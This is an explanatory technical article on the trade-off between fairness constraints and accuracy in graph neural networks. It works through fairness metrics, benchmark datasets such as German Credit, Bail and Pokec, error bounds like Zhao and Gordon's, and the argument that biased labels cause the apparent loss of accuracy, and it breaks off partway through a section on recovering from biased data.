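# Fairness and accuracy in graph neural networks: when fairness constraints lower accuracy, and whether contrastive losses prevent it

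## Background: classifying people in a network, and measuring fairness and accuracy

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a social network the nodes are people and the edges are friendships, and in a co-authorship network they are researchers and joint papers. A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for graphs. It represents each node as a list of numbers that combines the node's own features with those of its neighbours, and a classifier turns that list into a prediction. *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang et al., 2024) reports that financial agencies use such models to decide on loan applications, and that rejection rates have differed by race.

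Research on fairness in graph neural networks is mostly about node classification, predicting a label for each node of a graph, such as whether a bank's client is a good credit risk. Researchers choose a sensitive attribute (gender, race, age group, region, nationality) on which the predictions should not depend, and train the network to treat the groups defined by that attribute alike. Measured accuracy often falls when they train it this way.

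### Message passing and homophily

A graph neural network works in layers. In each layer every node collects the current representations of its neighbours, condenses them into one, and combines the result with its own representation. Researchers call this message passing. Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, write one layer as

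$$h_u^{k} = \sigma\Big(W_a^{k}\, h_u^{k-1} + W_n^{k} \sum_{v \in N(u)} h_v^{k-1}\Big)$$

where $h_u^k$ is the representation of node $u$ after layer $k$, $N(u)$ is the set of its neighbours, the two $W$ matrices hold weights that the network learns in training, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. After two layers a node's representation reflects the neighbours of its neighbours, and after $k$ layers everyone within $k$ steps.

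The effect on groups is easiest to see without the learned weights, when each person's new feature is just the average of their own and their neighbours'. In a network of six people, three belong to group A and have feature values of 1, 5 and 6, and three belong to group B and have values of 4, 9 and 11. Everyone is friends with everyone in their own group, and the only friendship between the groups is between the person with the 6 and the person with the 4. At first the groups overlap, since two members of A have higher values than one member of B. After one round of averaging, the person with the 6 moves to (6 + 1 + 5 + 4) / 4 = 4, the other two members of A also move to 4, and the members of B move to 7.5, 8 and 8. The members of A now all have the same value, and each person's value reveals their group, so a classifier can use group membership even if it is never given the group attribute.

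If each of the same six people instead has a single friend in the other group (1 with 4, 5 with 9, 6 with 11), one round of averaging gives 2.5, 7 and 8.5 in both groups, so the averaged numbers no longer distinguish the groups.

So a lot depends on who links to whom, which is usually summarized as homophily. Group homophily is the share of edges that join two nodes with the same sensitive attribute. It is 6 of 7, or 86%, in the first version of the example and zero in the second. Class homophily is the share of edges that join two nodes with the same label. High class homophily makes message passing useful for prediction, because a person's neighbours then provide evidence about that person's label.

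### Three definitions of fairness

Suppose a model scores ten loan applicants, five in each of two groups, and accepts everyone with a score of 0.5 or more. A true label of 1 means the applicant is a good risk.

| Applicant | Group | True label | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 1 | 0.95 | accept |
| A2 | A | 1 | 0.90 | accept |
| A3 | A | 1 | 0.80 | accept |
| A4 | A | 1 | 0.65 | accept |
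| A5 | A | 0 | 0.40 | reject |
| B1 | B | 1 | 0.85 | accept |
| B2 | B | 1 | 0.60 | accept |
| B3 | B | 1 | 0.35 | reject |
| B4 | B | 0 | 0.55 | accept |
| B5 | B | 0 | 0.20 | reject |

The statistical parity gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions:

$$\Delta_{SP} = |r_A - r_B|$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the shares of group A and group B that the model predicts to be positive. The model accepts four of five people in group A (80%) and three of five in group B (60%), so the gap is 20 percentage points. Many papers call the same quantity demographic parity.

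The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison among people whose true label is positive:

$$\Delta_{EO} = |t_A - t_B|$$

where $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the two groups' true positive rates: of the people whose label really is positive, the share that the model predicts to be positive. All four good risks in group A get a loan, but only two of the three in group B, which makes a gap of 33 points. The two measures can point in different directions. In this table the base rate, the share of a group whose true label is positive, is 80% in group A and 60% in group B. A model that made no mistakes at all would bring the equal opportunity gap to zero and leave the statistical parity gap at 20 points.

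Unlike these two group measures, counterfactual fairness concerns individuals. It requires that a person's prediction stay the same if their sensitive attribute were different. Agarwal and colleagues apply this to graph networks by requiring a node to have the same representation as a copy that differs only in the sensitive attribute. To score a trained model, they flip the attribute of each test node and measure the percentage of predicted labels that change. If flipping B3 to group A raised that applicant's score above 0.5 and changed nobody else's prediction, the model would score 10%.

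A good counterfactual score does not guarantee a small group gap. When Agarwal and colleagues trained an ordinary graph network on a dataset of credit card holders, flipping the age attribute changed only 2.0% of predictions, yet the statistical parity gap was 10.8 points. The network hardly used the age entry itself. Other features can stand in for it, and so can the neighbours, and the flip leaves all of those as they were. (Some papers also study individual fairness, the requirement that a model treat similar people similarly whatever their group. It plays little part in the dispute about lost accuracy.)

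### Measures of accuracy

Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, which is eight of ten for the loan model. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on positive cases (6 of 7) and the accuracy on negative cases (2 of 3), which gives 76%. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that the model accepts, here one of three. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of accepted applicants who are good risks, and recall, the share of good risks whom the model accepts. Both are 6 of 7 here, so F1 is 86%.

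AUC is computed from the scores alone, without the accept-or-reject decisions. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, and chance level is 50%. Seven positives and three negatives make 21 pairs. The positive case scores higher in 19 of them (the positive B3 scores below the negatives A5 and B4), so AUC is 90%.

These measures give very different results for a model that predicts the same label for every node. *FairGSE* (2025) points out that if a network predicts the positive label for every node, the acceptance rate and true positive rate are 1 in each group, so both fairness gaps are 0. In the loan example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 without changing any scores is enough to make every prediction positive.

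| Measure | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 (accept everyone) |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity gap | 20 points | 0 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 33 points | 0 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 76% | 50% |
| F1 | 86% | 82% |
| AUC | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 100% |

F1 falls by four points and AUC does not change, although the second model gives everyone the same yes-or-no prediction. Only balanced accuracy and the false positive rate show this clearly. The AUC row matters most because papers in this field commonly report AUC beside gaps computed from yes-or-no predictions. *FairProp* (2026) explicitly computes the gap this way for node classification, and uses the scores themselves only for link prediction, where no standard threshold exists. A method can therefore close the gap by moving people across the threshold without changing its AUC. Tavassoli Kejani,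 Dornaika and colleagues (2026), in *Homophily-aware Supervised Contrastive Counterfactual Augmented Fair Graph Neural Network*, report balanced accuracy alongside AUC and F1, and note that earlier work often overlooked it.

### Trade-off curves

Most fair training methods have a parameter that sets how much weight fairness gets. Agarwal and colleagues, for instance, minimise $(1-\lambda)$ times the classification loss plus $\lambda$ times a term that pulls each node's representation towards those of altered copies of the node. On a graph of bank clients, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1 cut by 94% the number of predictions that changed when the sensitive attribute was flipped. Predictive performance fell only at higher values of $\lambda$.

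A trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, shows how accuracy changes with the fairness gap across a range of fairness settings. To draw one, researchers train the network at many settings, plot each run by its gap and accuracy, and remove every run that another run beats on both. Suppose four runs give an AUC of 75 with a gap of 12, 74 with a gap of 6, 72 with a gap of 8, and 70 with a gap of 2. The run at 72 is removed because the run at 74 is both more accurate and fairer, and the other three form the curve. Halving the gap from 12 to 6 lowers AUC by one point, and reducing it from 6 to 2 lowers AUC by four more.

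Comparing a single point from each method is much less informative. If one method has a higher AUC but also a larger fairness gap, it may be better or worse than the other, or the two may have the same trade-off curve and differ only in how strongly they enforce fairness. A sounder comparison is to check whether one method's curve lies above the other's.

Dong and colleagues drew such a curve for FairGNN, plotting AUC against the equal opportunity gap. FairGNN trains the network against an adversary that tries to guess the sensitive attribute. They interpreted the curve as a barrier that stops the model from improving on both measures at once. That interpretation is reasonable for one method in one search over its settings, but the curve does not show whether the barrier comes from the data, since a different method could have a curve that lies wholly above this one.

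### The datasets

Studies in this area repeatedly use the same six datasets. Three of them began as tables with one row per person and no links, and Agarwal and colleagues turned them into graphs by joining people with similar rows. German Credit holds 1,000 clients of a German bank. Bail, also known as Recidivism, holds 18,876 defendants whom US state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. Credit Defaulter holds 30,000 credit card holders. An edge joins two people if their similarity is at least 80% of the maximum in German Credit, 60% in Bail and 70% in Credit Defaulter. People joined by an edge may never have met, and the edges add little information because they repeat what is already in the features.

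The other three datasets have real links. In *Say No to the Discrimination*, Dai and Wang (2020) took two samples, by province, from a 2012 snapshot of Pokec, the most popular social network in Slovakia. Pokec-z has 67,797 users and Pokec-n has 66,569. For the NBA dataset, they collected the Twitter relationships among about 400 basketball players, and 403 remained after players without links were removed.

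| Dataset | People | Sensitive attribute | Label to predict | Links | Group homophily (if links were random) | Class homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | gender | good or bad credit risk | similarity | 80% (57%) | 59% |
| Bail | 18,876 | race | bail or no bail | similarity | 53% (50%) | 78% |
| Credit Defaulter | 30,000 | age, up to 25 or over | default or no default | similarity | 89% (84%) | 67% |
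| Pokec-n | 66,569 | region | working field | friendship | 95% (59%) | 75% |
| Pokec-z | 67,797 | region | working field | friendship | 95% (54%) | not reported |
| NBA | 403 | US or overseas | salary above or below median | Twitter | 72% (61%) | 40% |

The homophily figures come from Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues, except the one for Pokec-z, which follows from the edge counts of Dai and Wang. The numbers in brackets are the homophily that random links would give, based on the sizes of the groups. In Credit Defaulter, 89% of links join people in the same age group, but random links would already give 84%, because one group makes up 91% of the people. Bail is also close to random mixing. The Pokec samples are the clear cases of people linking within their own group, but this depends on the sensitive attribute. *FairSample* (2024) uses gender as the sensitive attribute in the same Pokec samples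 and finds that links run mostly between the groups.

Base rates also differ between groups, though not by much. *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 72% of one gender and 65% of the other have the positive label in German Credit, compared with 41% and 34% of the two racial groups in Bail, and 78% and 73% of the two age groups in Credit Defaulter.

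Papers that use the same dataset name may use different versions of the data. Dong and colleagues list 200,526 edges for Credit Defaulter, while Agarwal and colleagues list 1,436,858, and the Pokec graphs in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026) have only 6,185 and 7,659 nodes. Results on NBA are also noisy because the dataset is very small. Dai and Wang test on half of the players, which leaves roughly 50 from the smaller nationality group, so one changed prediction moves that group's acceptance rate by about two points. In experiments by Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues, an ordinary graph network had an equal opportunity gap of 5.8 points on NBA, with a standard deviation of 8.9 across five random splits. Differences of a few points between methods on NBA therefore mean very little.

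### Do the links make predictions less fair?

The six-person example suggests that the gaps should widen in real networks with high group homophily. Dai and Wang tested this by training a plain neural network, which uses each person's features but not their links, and a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard graph neural network, on the same few hundred labelled nodes.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Statistical parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
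|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | features only | 65.3% | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Pokec-z | GCN | 70.2% | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| Pokec-n | features only | 63.1% | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| Pokec-n | GCN | 70.5% | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| NBA | features only | 63.6% | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| NBA | GCN | 71.2% | 7.9 | 17.8 |

Using the links raised accuracy by five to eight points but also widened every fairness gap. The statistical parity gap more than doubled on both Pokec samples. *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (2023) supports the same mechanism with synthetic graphs, where higher group homophily makes the network's predictions more biased.

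The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Qian and colleagues repeated the comparison, tuning both kinds of network over a finer range of settings and choosing the final models by a single rule. On Pokec-z the statistical parity gap rose only from 2.8 to 4.8 points, and on NBA it shrank from 4.0 to 2.0. The gain in accuracy from the links held up better, at about four points on Pokec-z and nearly five on NBA. Real links therefore carry useful information about the label, but on Pokec they also carry information about the group, which makes it difficult for any method to remove the group and keep the label.

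### Nodes and whole graphs

In the debate about fairness and accuracy, "graph classification" nearly always means node classification, though the term should mean predicting one label for an entire graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic. Dong and colleagues limit their benchmark to node classification and leave other tasks to future work, and Agarwal and colleagues list graph classification as a possible extension. *State of the Art and Potentialities of Graph-level Learning* (2023), a survey of methods for whole graphs, found that most fairness work had involved node-level tasks on single graphs. *Estimating Fair Graphs from Graph-Stationary Data* (2025) gives a similar account, and recent methods such as *Grad2Fair* (2026) still define their problem on nodes.

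Brain imaging offers a natural example of classifying whole graphs. *Understanding Graph Isomorphism Network for rs-fMRI Functional Connectivity Analysis* describes the standard set-up, in which each person is represented by one graph whose nodes are brain regions and whose edges are functional connections between them. The network predicts the person's sex, with 84.6% accuracy. It passes messages between regions, then merges the representations of all nodes into one for the entire graph, as *Explainable Multimodal Graph Isomorphism Network for Interpreting Sex Differences in Adolescent Neurodevelopment* also describes. In these studies, sex is the label to predict, not a sensitive attribute to keep out of the predictions.

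Work on fairness in this area comes close to the question but does not answer it. *Bias in machine learning models can be significantly mitigated by careful training* reports that a deep network for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease had a higher AUC for women than for men, and that a network for schizophrenia did better on men. Those networks took imaging features as input, and the study does not describe them as graph networks. *Fairness-Aware Estimation of Graphical Models* (2024) estimates brain graphs from 755 white and 118 non-white samples and reduces the disparity in how well the estimated graph fits each group, but it does not do any classification.

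The survey of graph-level learning predicts fairness problems for whole graphs too, on the grounds that message passing spreads bias through neighbourhoods. That argument does not carry over directly. In a brain network, the whole graph represents one person, and the sensitive attribute belongs to that person. Message passing never averages one person with another, so the drift towards a group average in the six-person example cannot happen. Bias could still enter through the labels, or through brain features that differ between groups, as it can in any classifier. Results from Pokec or German Credit are therefore weak evidence about brain networks, and weaker still about molecules, which have no gender or nationality.

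## The view that equal acceptance rates must cost accuracy

Suppose 70% of one group of loan applicants are good risks, and 50% of another. If a bank accepts 60% of each group, at least 10% of the first group will be good risks it rejects, and at least 10% of the second will be bad risks it accepts. A better model would not prevent these mistakes, because they follow from the acceptance rates. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) generalizes this to a lower bound on error, which is the best argument that fairness must lower accuracy.

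### Zhao and Gordon's bound

Let $b_A$ and $b_B$ be the base rates of the two groups, $r_A$ and $r_B$ the rates at which a model accepts them, and $e_A$ and $e_B$ its error rates. The proof starts inside a single group, where the error rate is at least the distance between the base rate and the acceptance rate:

$$e_A \ge |b_A - r_A|$$

A correct prediction adds equally to a group's acceptance rate and to its share of good risks, so only mistakes can make the two differ. If 70% of group A are good risks and the model accepts 60% of it, the model has wrongly rejected at least 10% of the group. The error rate can be higher than 10%, because a wrongly rejected good risk and a wrongly accepted bad risk cancel out in the acceptance rate.

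The next step compares the groups. One can get from $b_A$ to $b_B$ by way of the two acceptance rates, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

$$|b_A - b_B| \le |b_A - r_A| + |r_A - r_B| + |r_B - b_B|$$

The middle term is the statistical parity gap, and the error rates are at least as large as the terms on either side of it. Substituting them gives the bound:

$$e_A + e_B \ge |b_A - b_B| - \Delta_{SP}$$

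If two groups have base rates of 70% and 50% and the model accepts both at the same rate, their error rates must sum to at least 20 points, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. With a 5-point gap in acceptance rates, the minimum sum is 15 points. With a 20-point gap, which a perfect predictor would have, it is zero.

A model with perfect information can reach the bound exactly. It can accept 60% of both groups, with a 10% error rate in each, or accept 70% of both, with no errors in group A and a 20% error rate in group B. The two error rates add up to 20 points either way, but overall accuracy depends on the sizes of the groups. If group B makes up a tenth of the applicants, accepting 70% of both groups gives an overall error rate of only 2%. Zhao and Gordon chose to bound the sum of the two rates partly because the overall error rate can be small even when the error rate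 for a minority group is large.

The proof does not depend on how the model makes its predictions, so it covers graph neural networks of any design. It also takes the recorded labels as given, so a difference in base rates caused by biased recording raises the bound as much as a real difference of the same size.

Zhao and Gordon also proved a version of the bound for learned representations. It replaces the parity gap with a measure of how easily the groups can be told apart from their representations. No classifier that uses those representations can have a parity gap larger than this measure. Adversarial training, as in FairGNN, pushes the measure towards zero, which raises the minimum error sum towards the full difference in base rates.

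### How much of the loss the bound explains

The bound sets a minimum for total error, not for the accuracy lost relative to a model trained without a fairness constraint, which is what people usually mean when they say fairness lowers accuracy. If two groups have base rates of 70% and 50%, and a model trained without the constraint errs on 30% of each, its error rates sum to 60 points, three times the 20-point minimum at exact parity. Closing the gap in its acceptance rates might lower accuracy a lot or not at all, and the bound does not determine which.

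On the standard datasets, models' error rates are already far above the minimum that equal acceptance rates impose. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) reports that in German Credit 35.16% of the 310 women defaulted, against 27.68% of the 690 men. With exactly equal acceptance rates, the error rates for women and men must therefore sum to at least 7.5 points. If a bank approves everyone, they sum to 62.8 points. Any useful model would have a lower sum than that, but still one far above 7.5. Even the 7.5 is doubtful, because *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of fairness datasets, explains that a coding mistake leads users to believe, wrongly, that they can read a person's sex from a column that combines it with marital status.

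The differences in base rates that Qian and colleagues report for Bail and Credit Defaulter are similar, at about 7 and 5 points.

Zhao and Gordon's own experiment, a fuller test, used census records of about 45,000 adults, with gender as the sensitive attribute and an income of at least $50,000 as the label. The records have no links between them, and the model was an ordinary neural network. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a difference of 19.7 points. Zhao and Gordon then added an adversary that predicts gender from the network's last hidden layer, and raised its weight in steps. The last column below shows the minimum that the bound sets for each run, computed from that run's parity gap.

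| Weight of the adversary | Parity gap | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Minimum sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18.9 | 15.7% | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 19.0 | 15.9% | 27.8 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 11.3 | 16.2% | 28.6 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 16.6% | 29.5 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 16.9 |

Between the first row and the fourth, the gap shrank by almost 16 points and the minimum set by the bound rose by the same amount, but the actual sum of errors rose by only 2 points. The network was already making most of the error that the bound requires at a small gap. In the last row, raising the weight from 5 to 50 barely changed the gap but added 6.5 points to the sum of errors, and the bound accounts for only 0.4 of them. The rest came from the training method or from the high weight Zhao and Gordon used.

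### What parity costs a model that makes mistakes

For an imperfect model, a different calculation gives the loss of accuracy. It starts from each person's chance of having a positive label, given everything the model can observe. Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate rule accepts everyone whose chance is above 50%. Menon and Williamson proved in *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) that when the model may use the group attribute, the most accurate rule under a parity constraint sets a separate threshold for each group.

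The accuracy lost by moving a threshold depends on whose decisions change. If someone has a 55% chance of a positive label, accepting them is wrong 45% of the time and rejecting them is wrong 55% of the time, so rejecting them adds 0.10 expected errors. Rejecting someone with a 95% chance adds 0.90. In general, the added expected error is twice the distance between the person's chance and 50%.

Take two groups of 100 people, with the base rates of 70% and 50% from before:

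| Chance of a positive label | People in group A | People in group B | Expected errors added by reversing one decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25 | 20 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 45 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 55% | 10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 45% | 10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0 | 20 | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 50% for everyone, the model accepts 80 people in group A and 50 in group B. Closing this 30-point gap with the least loss of accuracy means changing the borderline decisions first, by rejecting the ten people in group A at 55% and accepting the ten in group B at 45%. After that, no borderline cases remain in either group, and each further change lowers accuracy five times as much.

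| Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 80 | 50 | 30 points | 77.5% |
| 60% | 40% | 70 | 60 | 10 points | 76.5% |
| 75% | 25% | 65 | 65 | 0 | 74.0% |

(In the last row, the decisions change for ten people who sit exactly on a threshold, five in each group.) Closing the first 20 points of the gap lowers accuracy by one point, and closing the remaining 10 lowers it by another two and a half. Menon and Williamson proved that each further reduction of the same size always lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. Small corrections therefore tend to lower accuracy only slightly, but exact parity can lower it much more. Zhao and Gordon's bound only requires the two groups' error rates to sum to at least 20 points, and in this example they sum to 45 before any correction and 52 after it.

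The two calculations agree when labels are perfectly predictable. Each person's chance of a positive label is then 0% or 100%, so each changed decision adds one error, and errors increase linearly as the gap in acceptance rates closes.

Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, extended the exact calculation to any number of groups and classes. For exact parity, the lowest possible error is

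$$\min_q \sum_a w_a \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} W_1(P_a, q)$$

where $w_a$ is group $a$'s share of the population, $P_a$ is the distribution of chances within it, and $q$ is a split into acceptances and rejections that all groups must share. The term $\tfrac{1}{2}W_1(P_a, q)$ is the smallest error rate one can have in group $a$ while dividing its members in the proportions $q$. ($W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least total cost of turning one distribution into another.) In the example, any common acceptance rate from 60% to 70% attains the minimum, an error of 26%.

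Real models only estimate these chances. If a model's scores differ from the true chances by 5 percentage points on average, Xian and colleagues' result guarantees only that the corrected classifier is within 10 percentage points of the lowest possible error. The classifier would still satisfy parity, apart from sampling error, which is largest for small groups.

Adjusting thresholds needs no retraining, so it is a useful baseline for more elaborate methods. Menon and Williamson tested it on German Credit, with age as the sensitive attribute, by combining two logistic regressions, one predicting the label and the other the age group. The results were generally competitive with a method that builds the fairness constraint into training. The second regression is needed because a person's group may not be available when the decision is made. In that case, the best rule adjusts each person's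 threshold according to the estimated probability that they belong to the group. On Pokec, a person's region should be easy to estimate because 95% of friendships are between people in the same region.

Smaller groups receive larger corrections. Changing one decision moves the acceptance rate of a group of 100 by one percentage point, but that of a group of 900 by only about a ninth of a point. Under Menon and Williamson's rule, the threshold for a group that makes up a tenth of the population therefore moves nine times as far as the majority's. *FairProp* proves that the same imbalance arises when correcting representations instead of thresholds. If a network removes the difference between the groups' average representations in a single step at the end, nearly all of the shift occurs in the representations of a small minority.

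*FairProp* makes the shift in several steps instead of one. It modifies APPNP, a graph network that first computes a representation from each person's own features and then spreads these representations along the links. After every round of spreading, it shifts each person's representation by the difference between the overall average and the average of that person's group. How far a representation moves in the end depends on the person's links, and it moves less for people with many neighbours in the other group. The results below are averages over 20 runs.

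| Dataset | Parity gap, APPNP | Parity gap, FairProp | Accuracy, APPNP | Accuracy, FairProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Defaulter | 3.5 | 0.4 | 80.9% | 80.8% |
| Bail | 18.4 | 3.5 | 67.1% | 66.8% |
| Pokec-z | 5.2 | 0.7 | 67.6% | 67.2% |
| Pokec-n | 6.6 | 0.2 | 67.7% | 67.3% |

Accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points, about as much as it varies between runs. That fits the threshold calculation, since the plain network is wrong about a third of the time on three of the four datasets and so probably has many borderline cases whose decisions can be changed with little loss of accuracy. On Bail, the plain network's gap in acceptance rates was 18.4 points, more than twice the difference in base rates, so much of it could be closed before the bound implied any error.

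Two of the models in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* were among the three with the best statistical parity in its comparison, but they lost between 2% and 3% in accuracy. That is much more than *FairProp* lost, though the experiments differ too much for a direct comparison.

### When parity costs nothing

If the base rates are equal, the bound is zero whatever the parity gap. If the labels are also perfectly predictable, parity does not lower accuracy, because a perfect predictor accepts both groups at the same rate. Xian and colleagues give one example where parity lowers accuracy even though base rates are equal, and another where it does not lower accuracy even though they differ.

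In one example, everyone in the first group has a positive label, and everyone in the second has a 50% chance of one, so the base rates differ by 50 percentage points. Accepting everyone satisfies parity and also maximizes accuracy, since any decision about a member of the second group has a 50% chance of being wrong. The error rates are 0% and 50%, which sum to the minimum the bound allows, so the fairness constraint does not lower accuracy.

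In the other example, both groups have a base rate of one third. A feature reveals each person's label in the first group, while everyone in the second has a one-third chance of a positive label regardless of their features. The most accurate classifier accepts the positive third of the first group and nobody in the second, which leaves a parity gap of 33 points. If the groups are the same size, accepting a random third of the second group closes the gap with the fewest added errors, but it raises that group's error rate from 33% to 44%. So even when base rates are equal, equalizing acceptance rates can lower accuracy if a model can predict one group better than the other. That difference in predictability could easily arise in a network where one group has more links or more complete profiles.

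Acceptance rates can be equal without lowering accuracy if the chances of a positive label are distributed the same way in both groups, because a single threshold then accepts the same share of each. Menon and Williamson add a weaker condition, that limiting the gap in acceptance rates does not lower accuracy if the most accurate unconstrained classifier already meets the limit. That classifier's gap tends to be small when the features that predict the label are poor predictors of group membership.

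### Why equal opportunity escapes the bound

A perfect predictor has no equal opportunity gap, whatever the base rates. Zhao and Gordon's argument therefore cannot be adapted to equal opportunity, because it depends on the constraint ruling out a perfect predictor.

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) studies a stricter requirement called equalized odds, under which the groups must have the same true positive rate $t$ and the same false positive rate $f$. With base rates of 70% and 50%, the acceptance rates are $0.7t + 0.3f$ and $0.5t + 0.5f$, so the parity gap is $0.2(t - f)$. The gap is 20 points for a perfect predictor and smaller for any other predictor that does better than chance. The paper proves that, in general, the parity gap under equalized odds never exceeds the difference in base rates. Its training method makes the groups' representations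 similar among positives and, separately, among negatives, so the network can keep the parity gap that accurate prediction requires.

Escaping the bound makes high accuracy possible but does not guarantee it. Zhao and colleagues' method was more accurate than its competitors on a dataset with balanced groups, but on an imbalanced one it lost accuracy in bringing the two groups' error rates closer together. Closing an equal opportunity gap can also lower an imperfect model's accuracy, though often by less than closing a parity gap does. In the example with 200 people, the true positive rates are 90% for group A and 79% for group B. Accepting the ten people in group B at 45% and rejecting two or three people in group A at 55% closes the gap and lowers accuracy by about 0.6 points, compared with 3.5 points for full parity.

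Many papers on graph networks report the gaps between groups in acceptance rate and true positive rate, and try to bring both close to zero. When base rates differ, a model must make mistakes to bring both gaps to zero. If 70% of group A and 50% of group B are good risks, a model can accept every good risk in both groups and also 40% of the bad risks in group B. Both groups then have an acceptance rate of 70% and a true positive rate of 100%, but the false positive rate is 0% in group A and 40% in group B.

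### Estimating a fair graph

The results so far concern predictions, but *Estimating Fair Graphs from Graph-Stationary Data* (2025) contains a similar theorem about the links themselves. It applies when the graph is unobserved and has to be estimated from data about the nodes, as when inferring connections between banks from their financial records. The theorem involves no node classification, so accuracy here means how close the estimated links are to the true ones.

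The method looks for the graph with the fewest links that is consistent with the correlations in the data, subject to a limit on bias. A graph is biased to the extent that the average weight of links within groups differs from the average weight of links between groups. In the theorem, $R$ is the bias of the true graph, measured as a squared difference, and $\tau^2$ is the most bias that the method allows. If $R \le \tau^2$, the guarantee on the estimate's error is the same as it would be without a fairness constraint. If $R > \tau^2$, the total error in the link weights is at least

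$$\tfrac{1}{2} N_{\min} \sqrt{G}\,\big(\sqrt{R} - \tau\big)$$

where $N_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group and $G$ the number of groups. The upper limit on the error gets worse too, and grows with the bias of the true graph. So the guarantee depends on how biased the true graph is, much as the cost of parity for a perfect predictor depends on the difference in base rates.

The lower limit on error is weak, like Zhao and Gordon's. Suppose two groups of 20 nodes have average link weights of 0.4 within groups and 0.1 between them, and the method allows a difference of 0.1 between these averages. The formula gives a minimum error of about 2.8, in a graph whose weights total 384 when each link is counted in both directions. Reducing the difference from 0.3 to 0.1 would require changing the weights by about 150 in total.

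An unfair true graph does not worsen the upper limit if the graph is dense enough relative to its bias. A second version of the method limits bias only indirectly, through the eigenvalues of the matrix that represents the graph. In experiments with enough data, its estimates were both fair and accurate even when the true graph was biased.

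## The view that the loss comes from biased labels

Zhao and Gordon's bound assumes the recorded labels are correct. If they are wrong, a model can lose measured accuracy by making better predictions. Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, gives the example of a woman whose loan application a banker rejected. A model that also rejects her is more accurate by the bank's records than one that grants the loan. If the banker was prejudiced and she would have repaid, though, the second model made the right prediction. Researchers usually judge a fairness method by how little accuracy it loses on the recorded labels, but Lenders argues that it makes little sense to aim for high accuracy on labels that nobody believes.

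### Ideal distributions

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, prove a general version of the claim, although they put the bias in the features. They assume that the labels are true and that half of each group is positive, so the base-rate bound is zero. Accuracy and equal opportunity still conflict if the features separate positives from negatives less well in one group than in the other.

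They measure this separation with Chernoff information:

$$C(P_0, P_1) = -\min_{0<u<1} \log \sum_x P_0(x)^{1-u} P_1(x)^u$$

where $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the distributions of the features among a group's negatives and positives. If the two are identical, the sum is 1 and $C$ is zero. The less they overlap, the larger $C$ becomes, and the best classifier's error rate is at most $e^{-C}$.

Their example is an exam whose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In the advantaged group, unqualified people average 0 and qualified people 4, so $C$ is 2. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4, so $C$ is 9/8. The most accurate pass marks are halfway between the averages, at 2 and 2.5. With those marks, 2.3% of qualified people fail in the advantaged group and 6.7% in the disadvantaged group. Lowering the disadvantaged group's mark to 2 closes this gap, but 15.9% of its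 unqualified people then pass, and its overall error rate rises from 6.7% to 9.1%.

Dutta and colleagues prove that there is always another pair of distributions for the disadvantaged group under which the fair classifier is also the most accurate one. In the ideal version of the example, the disadvantaged group's unqualified members average 0, as the advantaged group's do. The mark of 2 is then halfway between the averages of the unqualified and qualified members, and the error rate is 2.3%. The same classifier is therefore less accurate than the unconstrained one on the observed scores but the most accurate possible on the ideal scores.

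This is weak evidence about any particular dataset, because the theorem holds whenever one group is less separable than the other, whether or not anything distorted the scores. The paper acknowledges that the ideal distributions are not unique and proposes choosing the pair closest to the observed data. That is a reasonable convention, but it gives little evidence of which pair is true. An examiner who has only the observed scores does make more mistakes with the lower mark. Dutta and colleagues' other remedy, collecting more information, helps that examiner directly. If a second, independent test separates the disadvantaged group's qualified and unqualified members by one point on average, the fair classifier's error rate falls from 9.1% to 7.3%.

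### Recovering the best classifier from bad records

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, specify how the data became biased, and so can prove more. Group B, a share $r$ of the population, is disadvantaged. The best classifier accepts the same fraction of each group, and each person's true label differs from the classifier's prediction with the same probability $\eta$, so the groups have equal base rates. The training data can then be corrupted in two ways. Under-sampling keeps each positive example from group B only with probability $\beta$, and mislabelling records each one as negative with probability $\nu$. The learner minimizes errors on the corrupted data and may use a different rule for each group. It checks any fairness constraint on the corrupted data too.

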